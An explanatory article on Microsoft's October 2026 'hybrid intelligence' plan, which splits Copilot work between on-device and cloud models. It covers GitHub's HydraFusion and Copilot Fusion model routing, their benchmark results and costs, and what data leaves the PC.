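# Windows hybrid intelligence: how Microsoft plans to split Copilot's work between the PC and the cloud

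## What did Microsoft announce, and what led up to it?

Hybrid intelligence is Microsoft's name for splitting AI work in Windows between models on the user's own PC and larger models in data centres. Microsoft presented the plan on 7 October 2026 at an event in San Francisco and in a post on its Windows Experience Blog, *Building Windows for hybrid intelligence*. The post describes Windows as a platform for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, such as opening files or running commands. These agents are meant to run locally "when it makes sense" and use the cloud when necessary. Microsoft's definition doesn't specify when local work makes sense, and the answer can differ between products.

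Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shared the stage with Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft made four main announcements. It released Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a Windows feature that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. It promised stronger local models and routing, which means choosing which model handles a request. Copilot, the company's general AI assistant in Windows, would be able to access files and recent activity on the PC and act there, with the user's permission. Microsoft also opened pre-orders for PCs with a new Nvidia chip, including its own Surface Laptop Ultra. In addition to these, it announced smaller changes to Windows Search and gaming.

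These items were at different stages. MXC became generally available on the day of the event, and the first laptops were to ship from 16 October. Microsoft gave no date for the Copilot features beyond "in the coming months", Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*. Some of the press still led with Copilot. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft plays the Windows card in the AI game*, summed up the software side of the event as features that will let Copilot read a PC's files, take actions and run models locally. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*, gave the example of Copilot collecting the files a person needs for a tax return.

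### Models, tokens and agents

Most of these models are large language models. They have learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and they write answers or code one prediction at a time. They process text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Companies that offer models over the internet usually charge by the token, both for the text the customer sends and for the text the model produces. Engineers call running a finished model "inference". Local inference happens on the user's PC, while cloud inference happens in a data centre that receives the request and sends back the answer.

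An agent runs the model in a loop. Software for the tax errand would typically send the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model might answer with a command to search the Documents folder for the word "invoice". The software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which produces the next command, and so on until the files are gathered. Every round uses tokens, and the model has more text to read as results accumulate. One errand can therefore use far more tokens than one question to a chatbot.

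Nadella emphasized this surrounding software at the event. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) quotes him as saying that having a model "doesn't do much for anything" by itself. The model also needs external memory and a "harness", the layer that supplies it with context and turns its output into actions.

A PC can run an AI model on its main processor, its graphics chip or a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power chip for running AI models. On any of these, the model has to fit into the PC's memory, so local models are smaller than the largest ones in data centres. A Copilot+ PC is a Windows PC that meets Microsoft's minimum hardware requirements for local AI.

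Cloud models are usually stronger, in large part because they are bigger. Microsoft's marketing gives a rough idea of the gap. According to Millward, the company says its new Nvidia laptops offer last year's frontier capabilities, meaning those of the strongest models of a year ago, and that a class of far more powerful deskside machines offers last quarter's. Microsoft is unlikely to exaggerate such a gap when selling these machines, and a year is a long time for this technology.

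In return, a local model carries no charge per token. *Unmetered Intelligence* (2026), a report on Windows and agents by the analyst firm Signal65, defines its title as local AI that runs continuously "without per-token cost or a cloud round trip". Skipping the round trip can save time and lets the model work without a connection. The owner still has to pay for a capable PC and its electricity.

A local model can also keep data private, since the files it reads need not leave the PC. Herrera notes that this is one reason programmers and others have adopted local AI. In a hybrid system, however, when an agent passes a hard step to a cloud model, any text sent with the request leaves the PC.

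### Two products named Copilot

Microsoft's plan covers two assistants. Copilot is for general tasks, such as finding a document, fixing a setting or getting an errand done. GitHub Copilot is for programmers and comes from GitHub, the code-hosting service that Microsoft owns.

GitHub had a system called HydraFusion for choosing and combining models. In October, Microsoft promised an experimental preview for GitHub Copilot within the month that could also route work to models on the PC. The Copilot announcement focused on context and action. Millward lists organising files, checking and troubleshooting the device, coding and carrying out workflows, all on Copilot+ PCs and with the user's permission. Copilot would use local models for certain tasks and the cloud when necessary.

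Microsoft announced the features for its general Copilot assistant and for GitHub's coding tool separately and on different timetables, and a result for one product can't simply be carried over to the other. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the general assistant now has a coding side. Microsoft announced that change in September 2026 as part of a rebuilt Copilot desktop app, in a post that circulated as *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*. Press accounts of the October event added to the confusion. Herrera's paraphrase of Nadella mentions local AI "through products like the coding tool GitHub" before the article moves on to Copilot, and Millward's opening lines describe Windows hybrid intelligence as a whole as powered by HydraFusion. Someone reading both might expect GitHub's routing system to decide what happens to a folder of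 tax documents.

### From the first Copilot+ PCs to the "agentic OS"

Microsoft had already tried to sell local AI with Copilot+ PCs, which it introduced in May 2024. The first machines used Qualcomm's Arm-based Snapdragon chips with built-in NPUs, and AMD and Intel versions were to follow, HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX GPUs Are Coming To Level Up Copilot+ AI PCs*. Their signature feature was Recall, which takes regular snapshots of the screen so users can search their past activity. A lengthy delay and worries about Recall's security spoiled the launch, according to Axios' *Microsoft debuts Nvidia-powered Microsoft Surface Ultra laptop* (2026).

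Accounts differ on how badly the category did after that. GeekWire wrote in September 2026 that the attempt to create a distinct class of AI PCs had "fizzled", and Bowden (2026), in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, described a period of stagnation. But Pavan Davuluri, the executive in charge of Windows, said at the October event that more than 40 percent of the laptops manufacturers build for business are Copilot+ PCs, which comes to tens of millions a year. Microsoft also counts over 2 trillion local inferences a month.

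Both accounts can be right. A company that replaces its old laptops may get an NPU without asking for one, and the inferences Microsoft counts are for things like search, imaging and video calls, where few people would notice a model running. Neither number shows that anyone bought the machines for their AI.

In October 2025, Microsoft's marketing chief, Yusuf Mehdi, announced that every Windows 11 PC would become an AI PC. The new features would run fastest on a Copilot+ PC but would no longer strictly require an NPU, heise online reported in *Hey Copilot*.

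In November, while promoting a session at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference for business customers, Davuluri wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", an operating system with agents at its centre. The post drew fierce criticism. One reply quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's Windows chief wants to turn the operating system into an agentic* was "No one wants this", and others told the company to get back to basics. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, said he would see no reason for developers to consider Windows.

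Davuluri conceded to Orosz that "we have work to do", from inconsistent dialog boxes to the experience of power users, in a reply that The Stack reprinted in *We have work to do admits Windows president after agentic fury*. He also wrote that his team balances what people tell it directly against data from its feedback systems, and that the two don't always match, according to Windows Central's *Windows president addresses current state of Windows 11 after AI backlash*. That remark doesn't make clear how typical he thought the complaints were.

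Microsoft stayed on course, calling Windows "the canvas for AI" in *Ignite 2025* (2025), a blog post of 18 November. But it also started to pay more visible attention to ordinary quality. Davuluri became executive vice president for Windows and devices in March 2026, and that month he pledged that Windows would use fewer resources, respond faster, and have more reliable drivers and apps. Helm (2026), an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, wrote that people who manage fleets of PCs could hope for a quieter start to 2027 if the division was really allowed to put quality ahead of "AI flash".

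### "Unmetered intelligence" at Build 2026

In early summer 2026, Microsoft began promoting local AI again, this time with an argument about cost. *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) announced PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip on 31 May, two days before Microsoft opened Build, its developer conference. Microsoft called the benefit of local models "unmetered intelligence". Each token a cloud model processes adds to the bill, which is not the case for a model on the PC. For business customers, *Surface for Business devices now available with Snapdragon X2 Series platforms* presented local AI as a way to expand their use of AI without surprises.

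Foley (2026), Helm's colleague at Directions on Microsoft, wrote that Microsoft had been trying, and largely failing, to get customers excited about running AI locally, even though it could help cut their cloud bills. On the first Copilot+ PCs, in 2024, local models mostly improved particular features, but Axios described agents that work through long tasks on a PC as the "fresh opening" Microsoft now saw for itself. Such agents use large numbers of tokens and need access to what is stored on the PC.

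The repairs to Windows may belong to the same effort. Thurrott's *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows*, based on recordings of Build's Windows sessions, makes the connection in its headline. On this reading, Microsoft needs a sound operating system for its agents at least as much as for the users who complained. This is an outsider's inference about motive, but it fits how Davuluri has described the engineering.

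### What Davuluri told GeekWire, and Microsoft's reasons

Davuluri talked to GeekWire for a profile in September 2026, a few weeks before the San Francisco event. The interviewer wrote that he had learned "the hard way" not to call Windows an agentic OS, and that he has since changed how he talks about the direction of Windows without making a complete U-turn. The article doesn't quote Davuluri on the backlash. It does quote him saying that Windows is "also going to add these agentic workloads", though he said people will remain its users. He said that his team was starting with the system's foundations, such as security and the identity of agents, and leaving the user interface for later.

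He used the same language in October, telling the audience, "We're building the OS for hybrid intelligence." According to Millward, he then explained that Microsoft was moving beyond operating systems for applications to one for agents that work independently of people for hours at a time. That seems to be the same thing as an agentic OS.

In the October post, Microsoft justifies the plan by arguing that agents need more computing power and tighter control than ordinary apps because they can run around the clock, write code and access files, often with nobody watching each step. It plans for local models to provide some of that power while "helping your tokens go further". Microsoft also has the advantage of a large user base. In its training course for developers, *The shift towards local hybrid AI*, it reports nearly one billion monthly active Windows 11 devices, though that figure includes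 every Windows 11 machine, regardless of which models it can run.

Herrera gives a commercial motive for the plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the lead in the most advanced models, and Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI, in which it invested $13 billion, has weakened. Microsoft is betting instead on a strong presence at every level, from the device and its operating system to the cloud. In this context, Nadella's remark that a model does little by itself is also an argument for what Microsoft sells around the model.

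Microsoft first has to win back some goodwill because, as Herrera recalls, many users complained about Copilot's constant presence in Windows. The company's October plans are somewhat cautious in this respect. Copilot will need permission before it uses what is on the PC, and a planned link between Copilot and Windows Search will stay off unless the user turns it on.

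## How does HydraFusion choose and combine models?

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* (2026) introduced the system on 4 September as a research preview for GitHub Copilot. Programmers select it from the model menu, but it is software that coordinates several models. GitHub uses "orchestration" to mean having several models work on one request in a set order.

GitHub Copilot already had a simpler feature called Auto, which picks one model for each request. HydraFusion also picks a workflow and can use several models in a single turn, according to a 30 September release note (GitHub, 2026). GitHub presents it as part of a plan to route work among local models, cloud models and combinations of models.

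### Scoring the request

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes a system that estimates how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a coding request needs, then picks the simplest workflow likely to meet a required level of quality. Renaming a variable needs little of any of these. Finding out why a program freezes once a week may take a lot of reasoning and debugging, but only a few lines of new code.

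GitHub's post doesn't explain how the system produces these scores, but an earlier research paper probably does. *HyDRA* (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026), published in May, describes the router behind Auto, which uses the same four scores. Three of the paper's six authors are on the HydraFusion team, though the newer system may differ in its details.

In HyDRA, a small language model reads up to 512 tokens of the programmer's latest message and produces four scores between 0 and 1. To train it, the researchers took about 50,000 requests from GitHub Copilot users who had agreed to share their data. When a request made sense on its own, a cheap model and a strong model both answered it, and a third model graded the two answers on each ability. The strong model's lead over the cheap one became the score, so a request that both models handle equally well gets a zero, even if it looks hard.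 Many other requests depended on project files that the grader couldn't see. For most of these, the researchers assumed a high need, which pushes the router towards stronger models.

Every available model has a profile with the same four abilities, which the researchers calculated mainly from public benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The router then works out how far each model falls short of what the request needs:

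shortfall = sum over the four abilities of: weight × max(0, need − ability)

HydraFusion picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is within a set limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request needs 0.7 in debugging and 0.3 in code generation, and that all weights are 1. A cheap model with 0.4 in debugging and 0.8 in code generation has a shortfall of 0.3, because its surplus in code generation doesn't make up for its weak debugging. A more expensive model with 0.65 in debugging and 0.6 in code generation has a shortfall of 0.05. HydraFusion would pick the more expensive model if the limit were 0.1 and the cheap one if it were 0.4.

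GitHub can trade quality for lower cost by changing one number, the limit. Garg and colleagues tested the router on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. With a limit of 0.24, the router solved 74.0 percent of them and cost 54 percent less than always using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 74.2 percent. With a limit of 0.64, it solved 71.0 percent and cost 72.5 percent less.

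The same experiment suggests why a combination of models might do better than any one of them. A perfect router, which always picks a model that will succeed if there is one, would have solved 86.2 percent of the problems. So the models failed on partly different problems, and matching models to problems better could have raised the score.

Auto chooses a model at the start of a conversation and again only after the software has condensed the conversation's history. It doesn't switch at other times because providers charge 90 percent less for text that a model has recently processed, and switching forfeits that discount. Auto therefore keeps using the same model even if a task turns out to be harder than it looked. HydraFusion can call in another model during the turn, which should help in these cases.

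### Single, cascade and critique

Suppose a programmer asks for a fix to a login page that rejects valid passwords. HydraFusion can handle this in three ways.

In the "single" workflow, one model does the whole job, searching the code, editing the files and running the tests as an ordinary coding agent would. This is the fastest and cheapest choice when the model is good enough for the task.

In a "cascade", an efficient model attempts the fix first, and a quality gate checks whether the attempt is acceptable. If it is, the programmer gets that fix; otherwise, the task goes to a stronger model. According to a diagram GitHub published in October, the gate is itself a model acting as a judge, and the stronger model starts afresh instead of repairing the draft.

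In a "critique", one model drafts the fix and a model from another family reviews it. If an Anthropic model wrote the draft, for instance, an OpenAI model might look for a case the draft overlooked, such as passwords with accented letters. The first model then revises its work once. In the October version, the critic can also approve the draft with no revision.

Using a critic from another model family makes sense because models from the same company are likely to miss some of the same problems. The critic is read-only and has no tools, so it can't damage the project, but it also can't run the code to check its objections.

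GitHub reasons that a second opinion helps more on some tasks than another unaided attempt. But it hasn't reported how much each workflow contributes to its results. Some of the benefit may come from choosing the right single model, which Auto already tries to do.

### When a cascade saves money

The average cost of a cascade follows from its steps. The system always pays for the draft and the check, and it pays for the strong model only when a task escalates:

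expected cost = draft + check + (escalation rate × strong model)

Suppose, with invented prices, that a draft costs 1, the check costs 0.2 and the strong model costs 5. If 20 percent of tasks escalate, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 + (0.2 × 5) = 2.2, which is 56 percent less than sending everything to the strong model. If 50 percent escalate, the average is 3.7. The cascade is cheaper only if fewer than 76 percent of tasks escalate, since 1.2 + (5 × 0.76) = 5. If every task escalated, the average would be 6.2, compared with 5 for using the strong model alone.

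A cheap draft model can fail often and still reduce the total cost. If the draft cost 2 instead of 1, the break-even failure rate would fall to 56 percent.

The quality of the result depends on the judge, which can waste money by rejecting a good draft or give the programmer a faulty fix by accepting a bad one. In an example with 100 tasks and the same invented prices, the cheap model gets 70 right. The judge accepts 63 of those 70, along with 6 of the 30 wrong ones, and sends the remaining 31 tasks to the strong model. The average cost per task is 2.75, which is 45 percent less than using the strong model for everything.

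Suppose also that the strong model can solve all the tasks the cheap one can and half of the others. On its own, it would solve 85. The cascade solves 82 because the judge let through six bad drafts, including three on tasks the strong model would have solved. This trade-off is good for many purposes, but may not be for a programmer who has to track down the faulty fixes. A cascade can also beat the strong model if the cheap one solves some tasks that the strong one fails.

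The escalated tasks are slow, too. The programmer has to wait for the draft, the check and then the strong model's full attempt.

### Five operating principles and a search for the best rules

When several models work on the same code, costs can add up unnoticed, and a workflow that stops halfway could leave the project in a mess. GitHub lists five operating principles to prevent this. These include "complete accounting", which means adding up the cost of every step, including retries and escalations, and "bounded execution", which gives each step a time limit and a defined way to cancel it. Under "isolated review", reviewing models have no tools, while models that write code work in the shared project with the usual permission checks.

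"Fail-safe application" means a workflow changes nothing in the project if someone cancels it or it fails validation. "Validated routing" checks the fallback plan before the workflow starts, and confirms that the workflow is sound and its models are available. The programmer receives one answer and one set of changes. Internally, the system records the role, outcome, cost and delay of each step.

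GitHub also needed a routing policy, its term for the rules that determine which scores lead to which workflow and models. Its engineers used beam search to find one instead of adjusting the thresholds by hand. Beam search builds a solution in stages and keeps only a few of the best versions at each stage. If it keeps three versions and can extend each in ten ways, it tests 30 candidates, keeps the best three and extends those. This is much quicker than trying every combination, but it can discard a version that would have led to the best solution. GitHub calls the resulting policy "optimal", but beam search can't normally guarantee that.

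The engineers compared each candidate with a fixed baseline on quality, cost and types of failure. They did this over many rounds on three benchmarks, and reported their main results on the same three.

### The tests against Claude Opus 5

GitHub mainly compared HydraFusion with Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic. Quality here means the share of tasks with a confirmed correct result, and the cost estimates cover every step of a workflow.

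| Benchmark | Type of task | Quality compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Multi-step work in a command-line terminal | +4.9 points | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE | Difficult fixes in large codebases | −1.5 points | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench | Replayed GitHub Copilot sessions | −0.1 points | 65% lower |

GitHub said that HydraFusion "matched or exceeded" Opus 5, which is a little generous because it scored lower on DeepSWE. DeepSWE is also the more demanding test, as GitHub concedes that TerminalBench 2.1 is relatively saturated, meaning that strong systems already solve most of it. The savings were smallest on DeepSWE, as one would expect if hard tasks escalate more often.

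The differences in quality amount to only a few tasks. TerminalBench 2.1 has 89 tasks and DeepSWE has 113, according to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. If GitHub used the full sets, the 4.9-point lead on TerminalBench is about four tasks, and the 1.5-point deficit on DeepSWE is about two. In a separate analysis of TerminalBench 2.0, GitHub noted that scores on this kind of benchmark vary between runs. The cost savings are much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

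Tuning on the test tasks is a more serious problem. The table shows only the best tuned configuration, and an engineer who tries many policies and reports the best one will favor policies that happen to suit those tasks. GitHub tried to limit this by optimizing across all three benchmarks, but it didn't report results on any benchmark it hadn't used for tuning.

There are other reasons for caution. GitHub ran the tests offline, and one of the benchmarks is its own. All models ran at a medium reasoning level, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Opus 5 might have solved more tasks and cost more at a higher level. GitHub also advised people to start with substantial, well-defined coding tasks that fit into a single prompt, and planned to work on longer exchanges next.

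The older router suggests how much benchmark savings can shrink in practice. Garg and colleagues compared it with its predecessor in a 14-day live test, with close to a million users in each group. They estimated that it saved 7 to 20 percent compared with sending every request to the most capable model, far below the 54 percent on SWE-Bench Verified. The two figures have different baselines, so the gap is only approximate. Compared with its predecessor, the router cut the cost of each request by 2.3 percent, but people sent more requests and the total bill stayed about the same. It also reduced GitHub Copilot's errors per turn by 17.7 percent.

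### From HydraFusion to Copilot Fusion

On 28 October GitHub merged HydraFusion and Auto into a generally available product, Copilot Fusion. It keeps the three workflows and lets the programmer choose an effort level (GitHub, 2026). "Standard" favours versatile models for everyday coding, "High" favours capable ones for harder problems, and "Max" favours the most capable. GitHub automatically moved users of Auto, HydraFusion and HydraFusion Max to the corresponding levels.

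In *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, told Franzen (2026) that Fusion is "an orchestration engine at runtime" and should spare people from constantly thinking about models. That convenience may matter more than the elaborate workflows. An AT&T engineer quoted by GitHub said that developers there used to select a powerful model for a difficult task and then forget to switch back. Fusion Standard cut the resulting waste by picking a suitable model each time.

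At release, the pool included Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI. GitHub (2026) added more models on 17 November. Companies can choose which models Fusion may use. An administrator who allows only one provider's models would presumably lose much of the benefit of having a critic from another model family.

### How Copilot Fusion did in outside tests

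Artificial Analysis tested Fusion Max for its Coding Agent Index, which gives three benchmarks equal weight. In October it used version 2.0 of the index, which covered terminal work, changes to open-source projects and questions about how existing code behaves. The results are better evidence than GitHub's own tests because an outside firm ran the benchmarks and GitHub had tuned HydraFusion on three different ones.

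GitHub's Fusion Max scored 60, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 62 with Opus 5.5 at its Max setting. Fusion Max cost an average of $5.59 per task, compared with $11.42 for Claude Code, according to Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026). Devin Fusion, a competing system that also combines models, scored 62 at $8.00 per task.

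Fusion Max led on terminal tasks with a score of 71, but trailed Claude Code by 51 to 56 on changes to open-source projects. It also lagged on questions about code, with 57. A team that mostly changes existing projects would have had some reason to prefer Claude Code despite the price.

Fusion Max used 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Claude Code. It also cost about half as much, so the average price per token was nearly the same for both. Franzen concluded that the savings came at least partly from doing less model work, and given the similar token prices, most of them probably did. In a simple cascade, the savings would instead come from cheap models taking over work from an expensive one. Fusion Max favours the most capable models, so the lower levels may well save money differently.

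This result was out of date by early December. Fusion Max ranks first on version 2.1 of the index with 60 points, according to 凤凰网科技's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), a Chinese news report of 7 December. Google's coding agent with Gemini 4 Neon has 59, and Claude Code with the newer Claude Fable 5.2 has 58. Fusion Max costs $4.13 per task, compared with $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max.

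The two scores of 60 aren't comparable. In November, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark of open-source changes with a new version, which has 132 tasks instead of 100, and updated the software that grades the terminal tasks. It also changed how it calculates costs, so the drop from $5.59 to $4.13 doesn't show that Fusion became cheaper. GitHub also added models in the meantime, and the published scores don't show which of these changes put Fusion on top.

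A one-point lead is narrow. The terminal benchmark has 66 tasks and makes up a third of the index, so solving two more tasks adds about a point. Fusion Max again scored well there, at about 71 percent, but didn't lead on either of the other two benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that a higher score doesn't make an agent the best for every kind of work.

Some of the savings figures are easy to confuse. Satya Nadella announced in December that Fusion could cut the cost per task by up to 67 percent, which matches the new prices of $4.13 and $12.61. GitHub's September post also gave a figure of 67 percent, but that was an estimate for HydraFusion against the older Opus 5 on TerminalBench alone. Nadella had also promoted savings of up to 77 percent. Franzen traced that number to GitHub's own tests of Copilot Fusion on DeepSWE, where it was the largest reduction, not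 an average.

### Speed and the experience of users

GitHub says that Fusion Max took about 40 percent less time per task than Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max in the October test. As Franzen pointed out, the Artificial Analysis article doesn't include these times. The claim is plausible, since Fusion used half as many tokens. But tasks that escalate can still involve long waits even if the average is lower, and a programmer who normally uses a faster model than Opus 5.5 Max may not notice any gain.

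Choosing a model typically added only 55 milliseconds in HyDRA, so any noticeable delay comes from running extra models one after another. GitHub's September update added more frequent progress messages to make it easier to see that HydraFusion was still working on longer tasks, which suggests that people had noticed the delay.

GitHub quoted a principal software engineer at Microsoft who found HydraFusion's reasoning "at or better than Opus". This is an employee's impression from internal testing of the September preview. The engineer at AT&T, an outside customer, said that Fusion's choices had improved over time but gave no measurements of quality or speed, and GitHub chose the quote for its own announcement.

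## How does GitHub Copilot decide between the PC and the cloud?

In September, HydraFusion chose among models in data centres. Microsoft's October plan added a local option, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, a coding model that Microsoft has compressed to fit on powerful PCs. In *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (2026), Patrick Nikoletich of GitHub and Stuart Schaefer of Microsoft's Windows team wrote that by the end of that month GitHub Copilot would determine when a task suits the device and when it needs the cloud.

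Programmers can leave the choice to Auto or pick the local model themselves. According to a Korean press report, *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다* (송, 2026), both methods were to work in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor; the GitHub Copilot desktop app; and GitHub Copilot CLI, which programmers use by typing in a terminal.

GitHub Copilot already had some support for local models before the October plan. GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026) announced in April that people could connect the command-line tool to models they run themselves. BYOK stands for "bring your own key", meaning the access key that most outside services require. Such a model replaces GitHub's routing, so the user must select it manually. The October plan added a local model that GitHub Copilot supplies and that Auto can select.

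The released version broadly matches this plan. According to the VS Code documentation, Auto can send suitable requests to the on-device model and fall back to a cloud model. Nikoletich and Schaefer had presented local routing as the next step for HydraFusion, but the documentation describes it as a feature of Auto. Copilot Fusion, which has since absorbed HydraFusion, is a separate choice in the menu, and people whose accounts don't include it still see Auto. Microsoft hasn't announced a cascade that drafts a fix on the PC and escalates to the cloud, though that would be a natural next step.

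### Following one request

Suppose the programmer with the faulty login page opens the project in VS Code on a Surface Laptop Ultra, leaves the model menu on Auto and asks for a fix. 송 reports that Auto first chooses a model based on the context of the task and the state of the cache, which is stored work from earlier in the session. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how Auto weighs these factors. It also hasn't explained whether Auto scores the request as it does when choosing among cloud models, or whether a low battery or a slow connection affects the choice.

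Microsoft also hasn't documented where this decision takes place. It probably happens on GitHub's servers, because GitHub referred in April to "GitHub-hosted model routing" and the on-device model works only for people who have signed in. Auto's existing router reads up to 512 tokens of the latest message. If GitHub uses the same router here and runs it on its servers, that much of the message reaches them even when the PC handles the request. The router is small enough to run on the PC instead, but GitHub hasn't announced that.

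If Auto chooses the PC, an open-source program called llama.cpp runs the model there. The agent's searches, edits and tests can run on the PC even when a cloud model directs them. Only a cloud model requires the results, including the text of any file the agent reads, to be sent to a data centre. According to GitHub (2026), GitHub Copilot's sandbox, which is built on MXC, restricts the agent's commands in the same way whichever model issued them.

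### Why switching is expensive

The cache matters because a model that has already processed a conversation only has to process the new text, while a different model has to process the whole conversation.

Reading a long conversation can take minutes on a PC. In Microsoft's tests, which 송 reports, MAI Code 1.1 Flash processed about 770 tokens per second with a context of 128,000 tokens. At that rate, reading the whole conversation from scratch would take nearly three minutes. If the conversation is already in the cache and a test adds 2,000 tokens, reading the addition takes less than three seconds. Moving a long session from the cloud to the PC could therefore cause a long pause before the local model starts to respond.

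Moving from the PC to the cloud is faster than the reverse, but it can be expensive because the cloud model has to process the full history without the caching discount.

Auto already switches between cloud models only right after the software has condensed the conversation. Switching between the PC and the cloud would also make sense then, because the new model would have less text to process. Microsoft hasn't confirmed that Copilot does this.

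### When the local model fails or is too slow

The VS Code documentation describes a fallback to a cloud model, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have documented what triggers it. Software can easily detect that llama.cpp has crashed or that the PC has run out of memory, but it is much harder to detect a plausible fix that is wrong. HydraFusion's cascade uses a second model as a judge to catch such fixes. If GitHub added a cloud judge to check local work, the judge would need to read the local model's draft, so the code would leave the PC even when the draft was good.

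How Auto handles slow local answers is also undocumented. It might wait for them, or it might switch to the cloud after some time limit. IT之家's *微软宣布Copilot混合推理架构* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the local model's writing speed on a Surface Laptop Ultra as 40 to 63 tokens per second, depending on the length of the prompt. At that speed, a 2,000-token change would take about 32 to 50 seconds to write, plus the time to read the request. Microsoft also cautions that keeping the model in memory between requests avoids reloading it but doesn't guarantee a steady response time.

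Switching to the cloud mid-task also affects privacy. The cloud model can't take over without the conversation so far, including any code and test results the local model has read. If the local model handles ten steps and fails on the eleventh, the text from all eleven may go to the cloud.

The programmer can check afterwards which model Auto used. In August, GitHub (2026) added this information to the desktop app for each completed Auto request, along with cost and caching details when available. The command-line tool also shows the model. But MAI Code 1.1 Flash also has a cloud version, so the model's name alone may not show where the request ran.

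### Selecting Microsoft's local model by hand

Programmers can select the on-device model instead of letting Auto decide. In VS Code, the on-device model works only in sessions that use GitHub Copilot's own harness, not the other companies' harnesses that the editor also offers. Users shouldn't have to find, download or serve that model themselves.

The desktop app required more work in November. Out of Office Hours' *Using GitHub Copilot with a (free) local LLM* (2026), a blogger's account of setting it up, explains that the app can't run local models without a separate copy of llama.cpp. The blogger installed llama.cpp, used a system setting to point the app to it, and added the files needed to use an Nvidia graphics card. The app then offered Windows ML, the Windows component for running AI models, as a provider. It found 102 GB of available memory, limited itself to 80 percent of that,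 and listed two models to download.

The process took more than three hours, mostly for reasons that wouldn't affect an ordinary laptop. The blogger's workstation ran Windows Server 2025, which lacks the necessary support, so the blogger had to reassign the graphics card to a virtual machine. The blogger had also departed from the official instructions for llama.cpp. Still, the experience fell short of Nikoletich and Schaefer's promise that developers wouldn't have to manage infrastructure decisions themselves.

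### Using other local models, including Ollama's

Many programmers who run models at home use Ollama, a program that downloads models and makes them available to other software on the same computer. All three versions of GitHub Copilot can connect to it.

In the desktop app, the user adds Ollama under "Model providers" and enters its address. GitHub (2026) explained in June that Ollama's models then appear in the same menu as GitHub's, and the user picks one for each session. Someone without a GitHub Copilot plan can add a provider when first setting up the app.

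VS Code can use Ollama or Microsoft's similar program, Foundry Local. In October, Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* found the menu's Ollama entry marked as deprecated, which usually means that a feature will be removed or replaced. Using a local model with GitHub Copilot's own harness also depended on an experimental setting.

Users of the command-line tool originally had to enter the server's address and other details as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. On 7 October, GitHub announced that the tool could discover local models. 송 reports that this covers models served by Ollama, starting with version 1.0.94. Ollama can give other programs a list of its models, so the tool probably requests that list and adds the results to the menu. This saves some typing, but it doesn't appear to make Ollama's models available to Auto.

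Models that GitHub Copilot uses through Ollama can run on the PC or in the cloud. Ollama's instructions for the command-line tool list six models, four of which have the suffix ":cloud". For these four, GitHub Copilot connects to a program on the PC, which passes the request to a data centre. Anyone who wants to keep code on the machine has to check the model's name as well as the address.

### What still leaves the PC

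As some press coverage warned, choosing the on-device model doesn't make GitHub Copilot work offline, but the command-line tool can be set up to run offline.

| Set-up | GitHub sign-in | Who chooses the model | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto, with the on-device model available | Required | Auto | On the PC or in the cloud |
| On-device model, selected by hand | Required | User | On the PC |
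| User's own model in the command-line tool | Not needed | User | Wherever the user's provider runs it |
| User's own model in VS Code | Not needed for chat and agents | User | Wherever the user's provider runs it |

People have to sign in to GitHub to use the on-device model, so at least that step needs an internet connection. Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained how long someone can work offline after that.

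The command-line tool also sends telemetry, which is data about how people use it. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot CLI review* found that telemetry and automatic updates are on by default, even for someone who uses their own model and never signs in. The tool's offline mode stops the telemetry. GitHub said in April that the tool could work in "air-gapped environments", which have no connection to outside networks. A programmer can therefore work offline by combining this mode with a model that runs on the PC itself. This differs from the automatic routing Microsoft promoted in October.

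The user's prompts and code go to whichever model handles the request, and with Auto, the model can change during a session. In Brethof AI's test of the command-line tool, GitHub Copilot never switched from the user's chosen model to one of GitHub's. The reviewers ran both of their tests on Linux. The tests showed that GitHub Copilot works without an account, but not that the code stayed on the computer, because the reviewers used a cloud model through Ollama.

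Another exception in VS Code is inline suggestions, which appear as the programmer types and still need GitHub, according to Brethof AI. These suggestions have to be based on the surrounding code, so a programmer who chats with a local model but leaves them on is presumably still sending code to GitHub.

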